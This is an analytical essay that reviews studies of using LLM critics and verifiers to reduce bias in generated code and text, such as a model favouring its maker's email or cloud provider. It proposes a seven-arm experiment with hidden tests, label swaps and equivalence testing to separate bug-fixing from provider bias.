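Good evidence supports pairing a solver with a verifier from a different model family on tasks with right and wrong answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks. They measured the verifier's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier. The benefit was largest when the two models came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself, and it shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept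 wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

By analogy, a critic from another family should help with biases that differ between families, such as a model's preference for its own maker's services. But the effect may be modest. In Catal and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its programs, and three models with no ties to the providers averaged 28.2%. Suppose such a model rewrote 28% of Gemini's programs, as in the bug calculation, and chose providers as it normally does. Google's share would then be:

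0.72 × 47.0% + 0.28 × 28.2% = 41.7%

That removes only 28% of the excess, and the real figure would probably be lower, since revisers tend to keep the provider they find.

Choosing a critic from a different model family offers little protection against shared preferences. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested this for factual claims. An auditor from the Gemma family and a Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, contrary to what the researchers expected. An auditor helped most when its pipeline's errors differed from the judge's. The arrangement with the least similar errors gained 10.0 points and the one with the most similar gained 3.0, although only six arrangements were tested.

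Adding more model families makes little difference. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), teams chosen for their diversity gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 15.4 for other teams that answered as many questions. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a panel of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the mix of families.

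Okawa's result is somewhat more encouraging. Depending on the bias she introduced, groups of identical models ended with m between −0.7 and 0.5, while a mixture of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. The mixture helped because its members had biases in different directions or conformed to different degrees. A developer who wants an independent critic should therefore check how often the critic picks company A when it writes the script itself, rather than judge its independence by who made it.

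If the critic were shown the alternatives, it could no longer overlook company B, but it might compare the companies with the same preferences as the generator. Song and colleagues' agents saw up to ten search results and still passed over better items from sites they avoided. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was considerably stronger when a judge compared two outputs side by side than when it rated each separately. Neither experiment gave a critic a list of equally good providers, so the effect of such a list on the invoice script is unknown.

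Another option is to hide information from the critic. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that agents treat their own answers differently from their peers', and that removing the agents' names from the answers reduces this difference. But removing the author's name from a script still leaves company A's name in it. To hide that too, a developer would have to remove it from the library calls, web addresses and comments, and the critic could then no longer check whether the code uses company A's service correctly.

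## When review does reduce bias

Review can catch some kinds of bias very well. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, had GPT-4o-mini check its own writing for gender bias. It flagged 77.0% of the biased responses and passed 94.3% of the unbiased ones, for a J of 0.71, compared with 0.15 for the best reviewer of repository code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. When checking for political slant, GPT-4o-mini flagged every partisan response and passed 87.7% of the moderate ones.

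Critics can therefore detect some kinds of bias. Whether one could detect the preference for company A depends on why gender bias and political slant were so easy to find.

### Bias that shows in a single response

Liu and colleagues built their gender test by asking three small models to "discuss a person practicing a profession in 10 lines". The request didn't specify a gender, so they counted a response as biased if it used a gendered pronoun, such as "she" for an unnamed nurse. They collected 1,000 biased responses and 700 without gendered pronouns. To stop a reviewer from scoring well just by looking for "he" and "she", they added 300 unbiased responses that used the correct gendered pronoun for a real person, such as Nelson Mandela.

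The test is still easy, since a short program that searched for gendered pronouns and made an exception for famous people would probably do at least as well as GPT-4o-mini.

The definition of bias also matters. The stereotype is a pattern across many responses, since calling one nurse "she" would be harmless if the model called nurses "he" just as often. The researchers counted every needless gendered pronoun as biased, which gave the critic a fault it could find in a single response. The Anthropic engineer did the same for web design by listing purple gradients as grounds for failure.

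The political test used 600 responses about how the United States should handle issues such as healthcare and gun control. The prompt always asked for the model's own perspective, and for half of the responses it also told the model to consider Democratic and Republican viewpoints. Two larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, labelled the responses, and the researchers removed the borderline cases by keeping only responses on which both models agreed. GPT-4o-mini's perfect detection rate therefore also partly measures its agreement with GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family.

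Liu and colleagues describe the gender result as a 77% reduction in biased responses, but the reviewer only labelled responses "Biased" or "Unbiased", and no model rewrote them. The reduction would be 77% if a reviser fixed every flagged response, which is plausible when the fix is to replace "she" with "they".

### The wording of the question

In every version of the review prompt, Liu and colleagues named the kind of bias to look for, but small changes in the question made a large difference. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results for four versions.

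| Question to the reviewer | Gender-biased flagged | Unbiased passed | Partisan flagged | Moderate passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it biased (or partisan)? | 77.0% | 94.3% | 100% | 78.7% |
| Is it unbiased (or moderate)? | 46.6% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 99.7% |
| Which of the two is it? | 50.4% | 98.5% | 100% | 87.7% |
| How probable is each? | 9.6% | 99.9% | 6.2% | 86.0% |

When asked whether a response was moderate, GPT-4o-mini missed 99% of the partisan responses it had caught when asked whether a response was partisan. Both questions allowed the same two answers.

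The headline figures come from the best of the four prompts for each test. A developer choosing a prompt without labelled examples could get much worse results, and a prompt that works for one model may not work for another. Gemini 1.5 Flash flagged at most 44.2% of the gender-biased responses, using the question that asked whether they were unbiased. Llama 3.2 3B did worse than chance with three of the four prompts. With the first, it flagged 34.2% of the biased responses and 49.5% of the unbiased ones.

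Some of the errors came from the same stereotypes as the biased text. GPT-4o-mini sometimes treated "he" as the normal pronoun for a member of a profession. Gemini's output justified calling a flight attendant "she" on the grounds that language mirrors reality.

Another experiment tested whether seeing the draft helps a reviewer. The models had translated French sentences into English, some of them offensive. GPT-4o-mini caught about as many offensive sentences from the French alone as it did with the translation as well. But it passed only 82.9% of the harmless sentences without the translation, compared with 97.8% with it. Seeing the draft therefore helped GPT-4o-mini avoid false alarms, although Gemini did better without it.

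### An equal split as the target

Gender bias is harder to see in who gets which job. Borah and Mihalcea (2024), in *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, had groups of agents divide up work. In one scenario, Rachel, Alex, James and Lily run a computer lab. Two jobs are technical, and the other two are keeping the sign-in sheet and organising the schedule. The agents knew only each person's name and gender, so they had no good reason to give the technical jobs to the men.

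An assignment was stereotypical if it mostly followed traditional roles, reversed if it mostly went against them, and neutral if it balanced the jobs between men and women. If S of N assignments are stereotypical and R are reversed, then:

bias score = (S − R) / N

The score runs from −1, when every assignment is reversed, to 1, when every assignment is stereotypical.

Each agent proposed an assignment, discussed it with the others for two rounds and then gave a final assignment. GPT-4's score rose from 0.44 before the discussion to 0.55 after it. The scores of GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral-7B were already above 0.5 and rose slightly. The discussion made the bias worse, as happened in Okawa's debates about stocks.

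Borah and Mihalcea then added a review step before the discussion. Each agent received a definition of implicit gender bias, criticised its own assignment and changed it if necessary. The prompt also said the goal was for one man and one woman to share the stereotypically male jobs, and for one man and one woman to share the stereotypically female ones. In some runs, it included three biased and three unbiased examples.

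On 32 new scenarios, this review reduced the bias of individual GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B agents by roughly half to two-thirds, and the discussion that followed now reduced it further. A version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had also trained to recognise biased assignments had the best score, 0.01. Borah and Mihalcea report that average scores near zero in their experiments did not result from equal numbers of stereotypical and reversed assignments cancelling out.

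GPT-4 overcorrected after review. Its score was negative, meaning it produced more reversed assignments than stereotypical ones, although the prompt asked for an equal split. Borah and Mihalcea do not explain why.

GPT-4 also recognised biased assignments more accurately than the untrained versions of the other two models. It judged 82.6% correctly, compared with 73.9% for GPT-3.5 and 59.4% for Mistral-7B, though it may have been helped by having written most of the test material. Yet when it assigned the jobs alone, it had the highest bias score of the three, 0.70. A model can evidently recognise stereotypes and still follow them until a prompt tells it to check.

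### A bias score that the critic can read

Sometimes neither a person nor a model can tell from a draft how strong a bias is, but ordinary software can measure it. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, gave a critic such a measurement. They had GPT-4o write programs that make yes-or-no judgements about people, such as whether a loan applicant is a bad risk. They then ran each program on real records, changed one protected attribute, such as sex, and ran it again:

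score = (people whose result changes / all people) × 100%

If changing only the applicant's sex alters the result for 150 of 1,000 applicants, the score is 15%. Chen and colleagues called a program biased if its score was above 10%. They chose this threshold as a compromise, since a few changed results could be noise and a US hiring guideline treats a 20% gap as a sign of discrimination.

The critic, called a bias auditor, received the program, its score and an explanation of the score. It decided whether the program was biased and gave its reasons. If it found bias, a refiner rewrote the program, the software calculated a new score, and the auditor checked the new version. This could continue for up to five rounds.

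The average score fell most in the early rounds, especially for sex and marital status, and more slowly after that. Scores sometimes fluctuated between rounds, and some programs improved much less than others. The table shows the percentage of 100 programs that were biased with no remedy, after the full loop, and with two remedies without a critic.

| Prediction | Attribute | No remedy | Auditor and refiner | Examples with reasoning | Attribute named at the start |
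|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Sex | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | Age | 99 | 47 | 6 | 0 |
| Income | Sex | 78 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | Marital status | 93 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Reoffending | Age | 82 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Reoffending | Sex | 74 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loop worked very well except for age in the income programs. The auditor decided when to stop, so it could approve a program with a high score if it judged the use of age reasonable. Chen and colleagues suspect that models nearly always treat sex as a protected attribute but treat age as one only in some settings.

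The last column shows that the critic wasn't needed. When the first prompt explained what a protected attribute is and named the one in question, GPT-4o wrote no biased programs. With a similar prompt that had the model think about which attributes it needed but didn't name a protected one, 93% of the income programs were biased by age and 87% by marital status. The improvement came from naming the attribute, which the loop also requires, because someone has to tell the software which attribute to change.

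### Remedies for commercial bias

Researchers have tested most remedies for commercial bias by giving the model instructions or information before it chooses, not by having its choice reviewed. These tests show what can shift a commercial preference, but the same instruction might work less well for a critic, because the critic would start from an existing recommendation.

In their work on BiasRecBench, Tang and colleagues added a warning to GPT-4o's instructions, telling the model to ignore popular opinion, check claims of authority, and judge products and people on evidence instead of brand or prestige. A sales claim on a worse product lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.5 points without the warning and by 8.5 points with it. On 200 shopping lists, that is a net loss of about 17 correct choices instead of 39.

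The warning worked better in recruitment, where it cut the loss from a false endorsement of a weaker candidate from 8.5 points to 2.0, and the loss from an invented prestigious background from 10.0 to 1.0. This may be because high sales are harder to dismiss than either of those claims.

Tang and colleagues also trained two small models on 50 recruitment examples with written reasoning that rejected the misleading cues. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, this training reduced the loss caused by a false endorsement from 12.7 points to 5.3.

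Song and colleagues compared a general and a specific instruction meant to stop shopping agents from assuming that the preferred site was cheap when a listing gave no price. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred site's product over one that met the same requirements.

| Model | No remedy | Same price added to both | Told that the site has no bearing on price | Told that the other retailer is usually cheap |
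|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Telling the models that a site's address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price" changed almost nothing, but telling them that the less favoured retailer is usually cheap lowered the preferred site's share by 7.4 to 22.5 points. That second statement could easily be false, and it replaces one assumption about a retailer with another. The developer also has to know beforehand which retailer the model avoids.

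Adding the missing prices is a more honest remedy. A critic with a search tool could detect that neither listing has a price, look both up, and send them to the reviser. This would check the assumption about Walmart or eBay against outside information, though Song and colleagues did not test this remedy with a critic.

### Conditions for success

Review reduced bias in these experiments when someone had named the bias, the critic had evidence of it, and the reviser had a clear standard for an unbiased version. The evidence was a pronoun, a list of who does what, or a computed score. The unbiased version used "they", split the jobs equally, or ignored the applicant's sex.

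General appeals to fairness don't meet these conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of generated code, such appeals did not make the choice of provider more even, much as the general statement about prices failed here.

*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is an especially good example of the value of a clear target. The researchers gave small models questions that invite a stereotype but can't be answered from the text, such as which of two men, one old and one young, is bad with phones. The right answer is always that the text doesn't give enough information.

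Mistral-7B answered 58.6% of questions about age correctly. Its accuracy rose to 87.0% with an instruction to avoid stereotypes and to 98.8% with written feedback from another model. When the researchers replaced that feedback with a bare statement that the answer is unknown, Mistral-7B was right every time. It also reached 99.3% without feedback when it was given the instruction and wrote out its reasoning before answering.

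The model's answers improved, but its ability to recognise stereotypes mostly did not. In a separate test, Liu, Qi and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to identify the group that a text stereotyped. It did worse after self-correction than before on four of the six kinds of bias they examined. A reviser can apparently follow a clear goal without being able to identify the bias behind it.

The invoice script meets only the first of the three conditions. A developer can easily write "check for provider bias" in the critic's prompt, but the script contains no evidence of that bias. Chen and colleagues could measure bias by running a program on altered applicants because the program made the biased decisions. The invoice script doesn't choose between companies when it runs because the model had already chosen one, so a comparable measurement would require running the model many times.

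It is also unclear what the reviser should aim for. A loan program can leave out an applicant's sex because the assessment doesn't need it, but every invoice script needs some way to send email. A firm could set a standard that can be checked in a single output, such as requiring the agent to compare three providers on price and features before it picks one. A critic could then reject a script without the comparison, but it might still accept a comparison that favours company A for poor reasons.

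### Correcting too far

A critic can also flag bias where there is none, or prompt a revision that creates the opposite bias, as GPT-4's reversed job assignments show.

When most drafts are unbiased, many of a reviewer's objections can be mistaken. If 100 of 1,000 responses are gender-biased, a reviewer that matches GPT-4o-mini's best results would flag 77 of them along with 51 unbiased ones, so two in five of its objections would be wrong. When GPT-4o-mini judged political responses by the other two models, it flagged 99.5% of the partisan ones but also 34.2% of the moderate ones. Liu and colleagues did not test what a reviser would do with a moderate response that a critic had called partisan. It might change a few words or add a slant in the other direction.

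Many tests of these remedies can't detect overcorrection. A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score from Liu, Qi and colleagues, even if it did so when the text named the person who was bad with phones. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a program that approved every loan would have a bias score of zero, because changing an applicant's sex would never change the result. The researchers did not measure whether the revised programs still made good predictions, but they plan to.

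Bias can also remain through a related attribute even when the score for one attribute is low. The income data record whether a person is a husband or a wife, so a program could ignore the entry for sex and still treat men and women differently.

The test of the warning prompt has a similar gap, because Tang and colleagues always attached the sales claim to a worse product. A model that avoided every "Best Seller" would have done well. Some best-sellers are the best choice, so a fair test would also need lists in which the best product carries the claim.

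Training can overcorrect as well. When Song and colleagues trained their three small models on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half of the time, the models' preference for Amazon disappeared, and they chose it over equally suitable products 50% to 52% of the time. When Amazon had the better product in only a fifth of the pairs, the preference reversed, and Amazon's share fell to between 18% and 25%.

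Even a critic that knew the exact size of the bias toward company A could not correct it by responding to every script the same way. Suppose 800 of 1,000 invoice scripts use company A, and the developer wants an even split among four companies. The reviser would have to switch 550 of the 800 scripts to other companies and leave 250 alone. If the critic objects to company A every time, company A's share falls to zero and the pipeline becomes biased against it. If the critic never objects, the share stays at 80%.

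The critic can't tell from a script that uses company A whether it should be one of the 550 or one of the 250. To decide, it would need a running count of earlier choices or a random draw. A pipeline that has either could use it to pick the company before the generator writes any code.

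## Designing an experiment that separates the two errors

A direct test would put scripts through review, then record whether each one works and which company it uses. A brief search of arXiv found no study that does this, though one may exist elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues came closest on the provider side by counting replaced companies. They created the bugs for their debugging task by deleting lines and variables, but declared the correctness of the results outside the study's scope. One practical obstacle was that most paid services require an account before a program can call them.

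*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured correctness and bias in the same reviewed programs, but the bias was social. GPT-3.5 wrote programs for 343 decisions about people, such as who is suited to be a journalist. Before it wrote each program, one agent listed the attributes the decision required and ruled out the rest, such as gender. Other agents then reviewed and repaired the program for up to three rounds.

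| Stage | Biased programs | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 48.4% | 75.8% |
| After round 1 | 28.0% | 79.3% |
| After round 2 | 21.9% | 81.6% |
| After round 3 | 16.9% | 84.0% |

The correctness score only checks that a program uses the required attributes and leaves out the others. Deleting a condition about gender therefore improves both columns, even if the program still makes the wrong decision. This may be why review seems to have corrected both errors at once. To separate the two errors, an experiment needs outcomes that can change independently, such as hidden tests that a program can pass using any of the four email companies.

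### Tasks with several right answers

Each task consists of a request, a set of hidden tests and several providers that can do the job equally well. For the invoice script, these are companies A to D. The tests can run against a local stand-in for each company's service, a small program that accepts the same calls and records the emails it receives. The researchers wouldn't need paid accounts, but they would have to compare the stand-ins with the real services first. If company B's stand-in were stricter than its real service, scripts that used B would fail more often for that reason alone.

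Companies that look equal in their documentation may differ in use. Catal and colleagues had two authors check official documentation for every scenario, and still warn that the services can differ in maturity and exact behaviour. The experimenter can also have the generator write the script many times for each company. If its scripts for company B fail twice as often as those for company A, choosing A is sensible, and the task doesn't belong in the experiment.

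The researchers then prepare eight drafts for each task, one working and one buggy for each of the four companies. All four buggy drafts have the same bug, such as the loop that stops one customer early, and it is outside the code that calls the company's service. Half of each company's drafts therefore have a bug. In drafts that models write freely, bugs may be more common with some providers than others, so a critic that objected more often to company B might only be finding the extra mistakes that the generator makes with an unfamiliar service.

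These drafts show how a critic treats each company, but only 25% of them recommend company A, far below the share a biased generator would produce. The experiment therefore also needs drafts in which the generator chooses the company. Those drafts would also contain the model's own bugs, which are usually harder to catch than planted ones.

A few tasks should have a wrong answer. If the request says that customer data must stay in the European Union and company A stores it elsewhere, a competent critic should object to company A. A critic that misses this plain breach is probably not examining the provider, or doesn't know where the company keeps its data. Its failure to object on the other tasks would then provide little evidence about bias.

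### Seven arms

The experiment compares seven conditions, or arms, which all start from the same tasks and drafts. The arms with a critic also use the same reviser and number of rounds, so they differ only in the critic's model, instructions or information.

| Arm | Procedure |
|---|---|
| No review | The draft goes straight to the hidden tests |
| Fresh attempt | The critic's model writes a script from the request alone, at the same cost as a review |
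| Null draft | The general critic receives an empty stub in place of the draft |
| General critic | The critic looks for bugs, faulty logic and missing edge cases |
| Provider critic | The critic also checks whether the choice of company is justified |
| Critic from another family | Another developer's model receives the general critic's prompt |
| Auditor | The provider critic also sees how often each company appeared in the last 1,000 scripts |

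Comparing the general critic with no review gives the total effect a developer would get by adding a critic. The no-review arm has to run alongside the others, because a baseline from another experiment could make the same critic look very effective or fairly weak. In the experiments by Rabbi and colleagues, 60%, 48% or 36% of the programs GPT-3.5 wrote without review were biased, depending on the set-up.

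The fresh attempt controls for the cost of review. If it repairs as many scripts as the general critic, the developer might as well pay for another attempt instead. It also shows which company the critic's model would choose without seeing a draft.

The null draft arm isolates the influence of the draft's content, as it did for Ning and colleagues, and the same comparison would work for providers. Suppose the final script uses company A 80% of the time when the critic starts from a stub, but company B 98% of the time when the draft uses B. The draft, rather than the critic's own preference, would then largely determine the final choice.

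The provider critic gets an added question about providers, so the general critic should get one of the same length about something neutral, such as whether the variable names are consistent. Almost any added instruction can change what a model does, as the request for quick answers seemed to do in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Without the matching question, a difference between the two critics might not come from asking about providers.

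A critic from another family may have different preferences, but it may also be more skilled or stricter. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three agents score 117 research papers. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by an average of 2.8 points, a larger effect than any favouritism towards their own papers. A stricter critic sends more scripts to the reviser, which could change company A's share even if the critic has no preference between companies. Researchers should therefore record how often each critic objects, and run the fresh attempt with the second model too. Mixing families may also fail to remove a bias. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), a chain of agents from two families still amplified bias, by more than one family did alone and less than the other.

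The auditor sees the counts for each company, which no single script contains. To test whether it uses them, the researchers can show it the true counts for half of the scripts and false, even counts of 250 per company for the other half. If it objects to company A equally often in both cases, it is reacting to the question rather than the counts. The experiment must also penalise an auditor that overcorrects by rejecting company A every time.

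With 4,000 scripts in each arm, the six arms other than "no review" would need about 24,000 reviews or fresh attempts. These would cost roughly $3,000 to $6,000 at the 12 to 25 cents per review in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. Preparing and checking the tasks would probably cost more than that.

### What to record

The code outcomes are the fix rate f and the regression rate r. Because half of the prepared drafts have a bug, the change in the pass rate is (f − r)/2. A critic that led to fixes in 60% of the buggy scripts and broke 8% of the working ones would raise the pass rate by 26 percentage points.

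Company A's share should be its share of all final scripts, including those that fail their tests. Rabbi and colleagues counted bias only among programs that ran, and in one set of experiments the proportion that ran varied from 62% to 97% between designs, so they were comparing somewhat different sets of programs. If review repaired many of company B's broken scripts, B's share of the working scripts would rise even if no script changed company.

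The label-swap effect compares drafts that differ only in the company's name. This is easiest if every script uses the same wrapper (a layer of code that hides the differences between services) and names the company in one setting. The effect can be defined as:

swap effect = share of B drafts that lose B − share of A drafts that lose A

If the final script drops company B in 6% of cases and company A in 2%, the effect is 4 points in A's favour.

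The researchers should also count every change from one company to another, since opposite changes can cancel out. Here is an invented example with 1,000 scripts:

| Company in the draft | Final script uses A | Final script uses a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A (800 scripts) | 720 | 80 |
| A rival (200 scripts) | 80 | 120 |

Company A's share is 80% before and after review, but 160 firms receive a script that uses a different company from the one in the draft. Other firms may have moved from one rival to another, which only a table of all four companies would show. A developer worried about market concentration would see no change, but one whose programmers chose their provider deliberately would see a serious problem.

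Planting the bugs independently of the provider makes it possible to compare how often buggy and working drafts change company during review. If 5% of the buggy drafts switch but only 1% of the working drafts do, the bugs account for most of the switches in the buggy group. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same debugging prompt on bug-free versions of the programs, so their results don't allow this comparison. The combined experiment could also show how often a single revision both fixes the loop and replaces company B.

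### Showing that review left the provider alone

Suppose company A's share is 80% without review and 78% with it, and the difference is not statistically significant. A small experiment can miss a large change, so this result doesn't show that review left the bias unchanged. For example, the two orderings of Claude and Codex did not differ significantly, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them, calculated from the published counts with a standard approximation, runs from about 1 to 13 points.

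An **equivalence test** reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest change they would regard as unimportant. With a margin of 5 points, they assume that review changes company A's share by at least 5 points in either direction, and reject this assumption only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a large fall and one against a large rise.

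Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm, which the researchers should make before they see any results. A margin of five percentage points means 50 firms in every 1,000, which may be trivial for email but important for a service that is hard to leave.

The width of the interval depends on how the scripts are spread across tasks as well as on how many there are. A model that chooses company A for one request will probably choose it again for the same request, so 20 runs of one task provide less information than one run each of 20 tasks. Let m be the number of runs per task and ρ the correlation between runs of the same task. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation reduces the effective sample size.

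For 200 tasks with 20 runs each, an 80% share and a correlation of 0.5:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5

effective sample = 4,000 / 10.5 ≈ 381

standard error of one share = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 381) ≈ 2.05 points

standard error of the difference = √2 × 2.05 ≈ 2.90 points

90% interval = difference ± 1.645 × 2.90 ≈ difference ± 4.8 points

The calculation assumes two independent arms, each with its own tasks. The interval is barely narrow enough for a 5-point margin, so the experiment would demonstrate equivalence only if the observed difference were within about 0.2 points of zero. If review had no effect, this would happen only about 6% of the time.

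Adding runs hardly helps, but adding tasks helps a great deal:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Scripts per arm | 90% interval | Chance of passing if review has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±5.1 | about 0% |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | ±4.8 | 6% |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | ±4.7 | 9% |
| 575 | 20 | 11,500 | ±2.8 | 80% |
| 800 | 5 | 4,000 | ±2.5 | 89% |

Using the same tasks in every arm, as this design does, also narrows the interval and takes less work than writing more tasks. Much of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, which largely cancel if the tasks that lead to company A more often in one arm also do so in the other. In the best case, where each task's probability of company A is identical in both arms, the interval for 200 tasks with 20 runs each shrinks to about ±1.0 point. The actual interval would be between ±1.0 and ±4.8 points, so a pilot is worth running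 before writing 800 tasks.

The analysis must still treat each task as a unit. Song and colleagues did this by repeatedly drawing whole requests at random, with all their comparisons, and recalculating the results each time. Drawing individual scripts would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

To support the claim that a general critic repairs code but leaves provider bias in place, the experiment must show a clear rise in the pass rate and an interval for the change in company A's share that stays within the margin. An interval from −9 to −6 points would show that review reduced A's share by more than the margin. An interval from −8 to +2 points would be inconclusive.

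### Finding where company A enters the chain

Many pipelines have more than a generator and a critic, and the bias could enter at any stage. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) traced wrong answers through a chain of three agents, in which a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on it, and a critic reviewed the result. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro took these roles in eight combinations and answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and school exam subjects.

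Barrak recorded the answer at every stage and compared it with the right one. An agent's change counted as a repair if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and as harm if it did the reverse. When the final answer was wrong, Barrak attributed the error to the critic if the critic had made a right answer wrong, to the executor if the executor had done so and the critic had not restored the right answer, and to the planner otherwise.

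Barrak concludes that most failures begin with the planner. The rules partly guarantee this, because they count any question that all three agents get wrong as the planner's failure. The repair rates are also hard to compare. Claude repaired 10.0% of answers as an executor, against 2.3% for GPT-4o and 1.3% for Gemini, but in one combination it received GPT-4o's answers, 40% of which were wrong on the exam questions. Gemini only received answers from Claude or itself, which were wrong much less often.

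Replacing only one agent gives a cleaner comparison. Four pairs of Barrak's combinations differ in a single role. The table shows the accuracy of their final answers in per cent.

| Replacement | Other two agents | Exams | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: Gemini → Claude | Gemini | 93.5 → 90.5 | 99.2 → 98.4 | 85.2 → 83.4 |
| Executor: Claude → GPT-4o | Claude | 89.7 → 86.7 | 97.6 → 96.9 | 79.5 → 79.9 |
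| Executor: Claude → Gemini | Gemini and GPT-4o | 92.4 → 92.4 | 99.2 → 98.4 | 83.8 → 82.3 |
| Critic: Gemini → GPT-4o | Gemini | 93.5 → 92.4 | 99.2 → 98.4 | 85.2 → 82.3 |

Each programming difference is one question out of 127. Barrak's text also gives the final logic score in the last two rows as 85.5%, not 82.3%, which would turn both losses into gains. The roles can't be ranked by importance from these rows, because the replacement models and the rest of the chain vary between them. To rank the roles, a researcher would put the same replacement model into each position of the same chain.

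The rules for blame don't carry over to the choice of an email company, since with four equally good companies there is no right answer to spoil or restore. But a researcher can still record the company at every handoff. With invented numbers for 1,000 scripts, the log might look like this:

| Stage | Uses company A | Moved to A | Moved away from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 700 | – | – |
| Draft | 800 | 120 | 20 |
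| After review | 805 | 10 | 5 |

Company A is already the usual choice in the plan. The executor adds to its lead, and the critic hardly changes it. (Real logs would also need a category for plans that name no company.)

The log doesn't record how the executor would have behaved with a different plan. To find out, the researcher can replace the planner with ordinary software that names one of the four companies at random. If company A's final share falls from 80.5% to about 25%, the later agents were following the plan. If it stays near 80%, they were overriding the plan and would have chosen company A anyway. The researcher then restores the planner and replaces the executor, and after that the critic.

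Catal and colleagues did something similar when they supplied the first file of a project. When a model chose a different provider for a separate job in a later file, it chose a service from its own maker about three-quarters of the time. A log of the models' own choices would have mixed this preference with the influence of the first file.

An agent that knows the whole project in advance can also choose one provider for all of it, which makes the first file look more influential than it is. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the full task list, wrote the files one at a time, and chose Google for the first file, 89.4% of the later files for separate jobs also used Google. When it received each task only as its turn came, the share fell to 75.5%.

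Replacing agents one at a time will miss effects that depend on two or more of them. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had a group of agents predict which students would fail a maths course. One agent explained patterns in the data and another made a prediction. The system accepted the prediction if it matched that of a conventional statistical model; otherwise, a judge agent decided. The researchers secretly told one or more agents to favour female students in borderline cases. They then compared the system with and without this instruction, adding the fall in women's predicted failure rate to the rise in men's.

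| Model | Sum of the effects of biasing each agent alone | Effect of biasing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |

For Gemini 3, the joint effect was almost twice the sum of the separate effects. This can happen because a biased prediction agent disagrees with the statistical model more often, which sends more cases to the judge. A fair judge can settle them fairly, but a judge with the same bias favours the same students, and it has more influence than it would if few cases reached it. Wu and colleagues present this amplification as a general pattern, but in three of the five models the joint effect was smaller than the sum, and for GPT-5.4 the excess was within the margin of error.

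Rabbi and colleagues' results suggest that how much one role reduces bias can also depend on whether another is present. A developer agent working alone wrote biased programs 36.0% of the time. The rate was 33.1% with an added agent to define the requirements, 37.0% with an added architect instead, and 20.8% with both. Each figure comes from a single run, and the proportion of programs that executed also varied, so the size of the joint effect is uncertain. With three agents, testing every combination of original and replacement agents takes only eight versions of the chain.

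### How the experiment could mislead

Equally good providers can reveal a bias over thousands of runs, because random choices wouldn't keep favoring company A's name when the researchers swap the labels. Tang and colleagues argue in their work on BiasRecBench that when options are equally good, the choice becomes random and a bias is hard to tell from noise, which is true of a single choice. Some tasks in which company B is slightly better, perhaps because it costs two euros a month less, would still be useful for measuring what the bias costs the firm.

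Using a language model to score the results could bring back the bias under study. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that when two small Qwen models judged which of two code samples was better, the order of the samples and irrelevant cues in the prompt affected their choices. Hidden tests can check correctness without a language model, and a text search for library names and web addresses can identify the provider.

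That software needs checking too. Two members of Catal's team labelled 400 outputs by hand, agreed on 93% and settled the rest by discussion. Their software matched 398 of the final labels, but the team had used those labels to improve it, so it may be less accurate on new code. It also found no recognisable provider in 7% of the files that agents wrote. If a reviser moved company A's name into a separate settings file, the software might miss it, and company A's share would seem to fall.

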